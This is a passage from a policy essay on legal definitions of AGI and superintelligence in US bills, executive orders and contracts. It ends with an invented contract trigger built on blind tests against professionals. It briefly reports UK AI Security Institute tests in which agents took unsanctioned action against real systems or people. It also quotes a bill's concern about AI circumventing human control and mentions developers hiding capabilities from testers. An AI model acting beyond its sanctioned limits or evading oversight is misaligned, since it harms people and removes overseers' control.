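| Compute | The developer exactly, outsiders by estimate | Better methods, more thinking time after training | Train a small model on a large one's answers, or waste computation to cross a line |
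| Revenue | Accountants, after the year ends | Strong models that earn little | Sell below cost, or delay sales |
| Capability in one domain | Testers with full access | Every other domain | Test weakly, or hide what the model can do |
| Date | Everyone | Any change in the technology | Move payments across the date |

### What US law means by AGI and superintelligence

The U.S. Congress has used the term AGI in a statute without defining it. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee must prepare policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and study whether adversaries are pursuing it. The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", but not AGI. An earlier proposal, *US Federal Senate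 Bill SB2604* (2025), would have put AGI in the committee's name.

This omission does little harm because the committee only has to study the subject and report by 31 January 2027. It can examine several definitions, and no company gains or loses a right when it chooses one.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defined superintelligence in a bill of September 2025, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). A system would need to have, or be easy to modify to have, all three of these characteristics:

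- It can operate "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It could potentially modify itself "in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

This definition of "superintelligence" sets a lower performance standard than the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, because the system only has to match people. The requirement about escaping control narrows the definition, but the words "potentially" and "plausibly" leave much to the judgment of whoever applies it.

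The senators based companies' duties on training compute rather than on the definition. A developer that trained a system with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a government testing programme and hand over its code, training data and model weights on request. The fine for refusing would be at least $1 million a day. The government would use the idea of superintelligence only to study whether such systems were likely to arise and what to do about them, with nationalisation among the options. The energy secretary could propose a replacement for the compute threshold, but Congress would have to approve it by resolution. The bill had not become law by early 2026.

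Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026 (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative definitions. One covers a system that can match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers AI with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

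The bill's phrase "a broad range" could mean much less than "most". GPT-5.2 Pro had already equalled or beaten professionals in 74 per cent of GDPval comparisons, so a prosecutor could argue that a model on sale before the bill was written would be illegal. The defence could point to the much lower scores on the Remote Labor Index. A contract can make a vague term workable by naming someone to decide whether it has been met, but American courts strike down criminal laws that don't give people fair notice of what they forbid, so the ban could fail.

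The same bill would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written its rules. The pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). The EU uses the same threshold but lets developers continue if they manage the risks. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November. Sanders plans to revive it in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

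The executive branch has given "super intelligence" a very broad meaning. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, it has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*. That definition covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set. An email filter that predicts which messages are junk would probably qualify.

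The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new federal definition, though only Congress can change the statute. In November, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission would make the term "super intelligence" mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). The mandate would probably require a formal rule and could face a free-speech challenge.

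Microsoft and OpenAI once considered replacing AGI with artificial superintelligence in their contract. If a company signed such a clause today without defining superintelligence, the other side could argue that ordinary software already met it. A judge would probably reject that argument because the parties clearly meant something more, but they could avoid the dispute by defining the term.

Trump and the leaders of six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that day. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the text, but neither that article nor Arnold & Porter's analysis mentions a definition of superintelligence. The accord's four layers are internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. They apply to "every company that is training and deploying frontier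 models", whatever those models can do.

The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, names no common auditor or single testing method. A contract therefore couldn't settle an AGI dispute just by referring to "the auditor under the accord", because each company may have a different one.

### Do safety rules need a general threshold?

One view is that governments don't need to define AGI because a system can be dangerous without being general. Astra reached OpenAI's highest cyber level while the evidence leaned against it meeting the charter's definition of AGI. Schwab and colleagues also cite tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which recorded 19 events across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A law that took effect only at AGI would not have applied in either case.

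Aguilera Briones wants definitions settled first, but only for claims, rules and contracts that depend on AGI itself. Researchers can study how a system behaves and what harm it could do without using the term. Sarma and colleagues similarly base each policy response on its own evidence. Security measures would depend on abilities that change the balance between attackers and defenders, and employment policy would depend on job losses and changes in productivity. An employment ministry could then act on payroll figures without waiting for anyone to declare AGI.

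One objection to a list is that it contains only the dangers its drafters thought of. SB 53 covers certain kinds of catastrophe that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It would not cover a system that put five million people out of work over three years, or one that let a single company lawfully outbid, out-lobby and out-negotiate all its competitors.

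Domain tests can also miss combinations of skills. A system might fall just short of the thresholds for hacking, persuasion and financial fraud, yet be able to use all three in one scheme. Schwab and colleagues cite a similar gap in the reporting rules in California and the EU, where regulators have no way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report. A system that learns quickly could also fail a test in March and acquire the missing skill by April. Chollet designed his measure of intelligence to capture this ability to learn.

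These are good reasons for a general category, but that category doesn't have to be AGI. The EU defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently, without comparing it to people. It then looks for "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so regulators only have to compare models with each other. But this standard rises as models improve, so an older model could drop below it while remaining as dangerous as before.

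For safety rules, a broad screen such as compute, followed by tests in particular domains, is a better choice than AGI because it can work before anyone agrees on what AGI means. This approach doesn't suit rights that depend on general ability. For example, the nonprofit that was supposed to control OpenAI's AGI could not have based that control on a test of cyber capabilities, because it was concerned with technology that could do most work.

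Few other governments have defined their general categories precisely. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that three-quarters of the binding instruments didn't define general-purpose AI. The definitions were mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where imprecision does the least harm.

### A trigger that a contract could use

The following example shows how a contract could test general ability without using the term AGI. The companies are imaginary and all the figures are invented.

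A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion pays 20 per cent of it to an investor, who also has the exclusive right to sell the developer's models. They agree to loosen these terms as the developer's technology becomes able to match experienced professionals at many kinds of office work.

1. **Kinds of work.** The test covers eight kinds of computer-based work. The contract names five: software, accounting, law, engineering design and medical records. After the developer has submitted a final version of its system, a notary draws three more by lot from a list of fifteen.
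2. **Tasks.** A testing body outside both companies commissions 400 new tasks for each kind of work during the six months before the test. It dates them, keeps them private and uses them once. Sarma and colleagues recommend private tests of this sort, with strict control over access.
3. **Human standard.** The testing body recruits professionals with at least ten years' experience who finished in the top quarter of a qualifying round. They may use any AI tools that were on sale when the companies signed, so the standard doesn't rise with every new model.
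4. **Conditions.** The system and the professionals get the same instructions and may ask one round of questions. The system must use the same harness throughout. Any further human help counts as a failure, and so does cheating.
5. **Pass mark.** Experts choose the better piece of work without knowing who produced it. The system passes a kind of work if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate is above 45 per cent. With 400 tasks, it must win at least 200.
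6. **Decider.** Five experts, drawn by lot from a list agreed at signing, decide by majority whether the testing body followed the rules and whether the system passed. Nobody who has worked for either company or a rival, or who owns shares in one, can serve. An arbitrator decides any dispute about what the contract means.

The developer can request one test a year. The consequences depend on how many kinds of work the system passes:

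| Kinds of work passed (invented) | Revenue share | Investor's exclusive rights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | All products |
| 1 | 18% | All except products for that kind of work |
| 3 | 14% | All except products for those three |
| 6 | 8% | None |
| 8 | 4% | None |

Each pass is worth two percentage points, or $200 million a year, so neither company wins or loses everything over a few disputed tasks. The exclusive rights end completely at six passes, but the contract names only five kinds of work, so the developer must pass at least one other kind that it could not be sure would be tested.

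Before signing, the companies should understand how likely systems of different ability are to pass the test. A system exactly as good as the professionals would have about a 52 per cent chance of passing each kind of work and, if the results were independent, about a one in six chance of passing at least six. A system with a true win rate of 55 per cent would almost always pass at least six, while one with a rate of 47 per cent would do so about once in 10,000 tests. The test therefore slightly favours the investor, but repeated attempts would hardly help a weaker system.

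If each task took a professional a day at $600, 3,200 tasks would cost about $1.9 million in professionals' time. Even if all other costs came to ten times that, the total would be about $21 million, a small fraction of what a single pass is worth.

A panel of five can't tie, but its members might resign or fail to agree that the test was valid, and the testing body might close. If there is no decision within 60 days, the old terms continue and the disputed revenue goes into escrow, an account that neither company can use. Within six months, the testing body, or a replacement named in the contract, repeats the test for a new panel to judge. If that panel also fails to decide, the companies split the money equally and wait for the next annual test.

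With six passes in dispute, $100 million a month would go into escrow. The investor could still gain half of it by causing two deadlocks, so it would have a reason to stall, though stalling would be less profitable than if it kept the money. The arrangement ends on 31 December 2034, whether or not any system has passed.

Aguilera Briones suggests asking of any AGI threshold who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies it, who can check the result and who may revise it. Here both companies wrote the rules, and they have opposite interests. The panel certifies the result, and the testing body publishes the scores and the tasks it used so that outsiders can check them. Both companies must agree to any change, and changes apply only to later tests.

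### How the trigger treats a system that excels only at code

Suppose the developer submits a coding agent that wins 380 of the 400 software comparisons, but only 120 of 400 in each of the other seven kinds of work. Because the agent passes only the software test, the developer can now sell its coding products through anyone, and the revenue share falls from 20 to 18 per cent. The investor keeps its other exclusive rights.

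The result would be different if the contract used an average. A system that won 95 per cent of comparisons in three kinds of work and 30 per cent in the other five would average about 54 per cent, which looks better than human even though the system would be far worse than the professionals at most of the work. Counting passes would credit it with three of the eight kinds of work.

If the developer argues that coding skill carries over to other work, it can use the test to prove this. The agent may write any program to complete an accounting or legal task, and if its programs are good enough, it passes the test for those kinds of work too.

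If the coding agent soon builds a more general successor, the developer can submit that system the following year. If that system then passed all eight, waiting would have cost the developer up to $1.4 billion, since it would have paid 18 per cent instead of 4. Without the wait, though, the investor would lose the same amount on the basis of a forecast.

The trigger still has gaps. A system could pass the tests for all eight kinds of work and still be unable to nurse a patient, so it would not necessarily meet the charter definition. A system could also be dangerous without passing any of them, so safety rules would need their own thresholds. Day-long tasks would provide little evidence of how a system handles projects that last for months. Week-long tasks would require about 70 years of professional work for each test, so the companies would have to accept fewer tasks and a wider margin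 of error.
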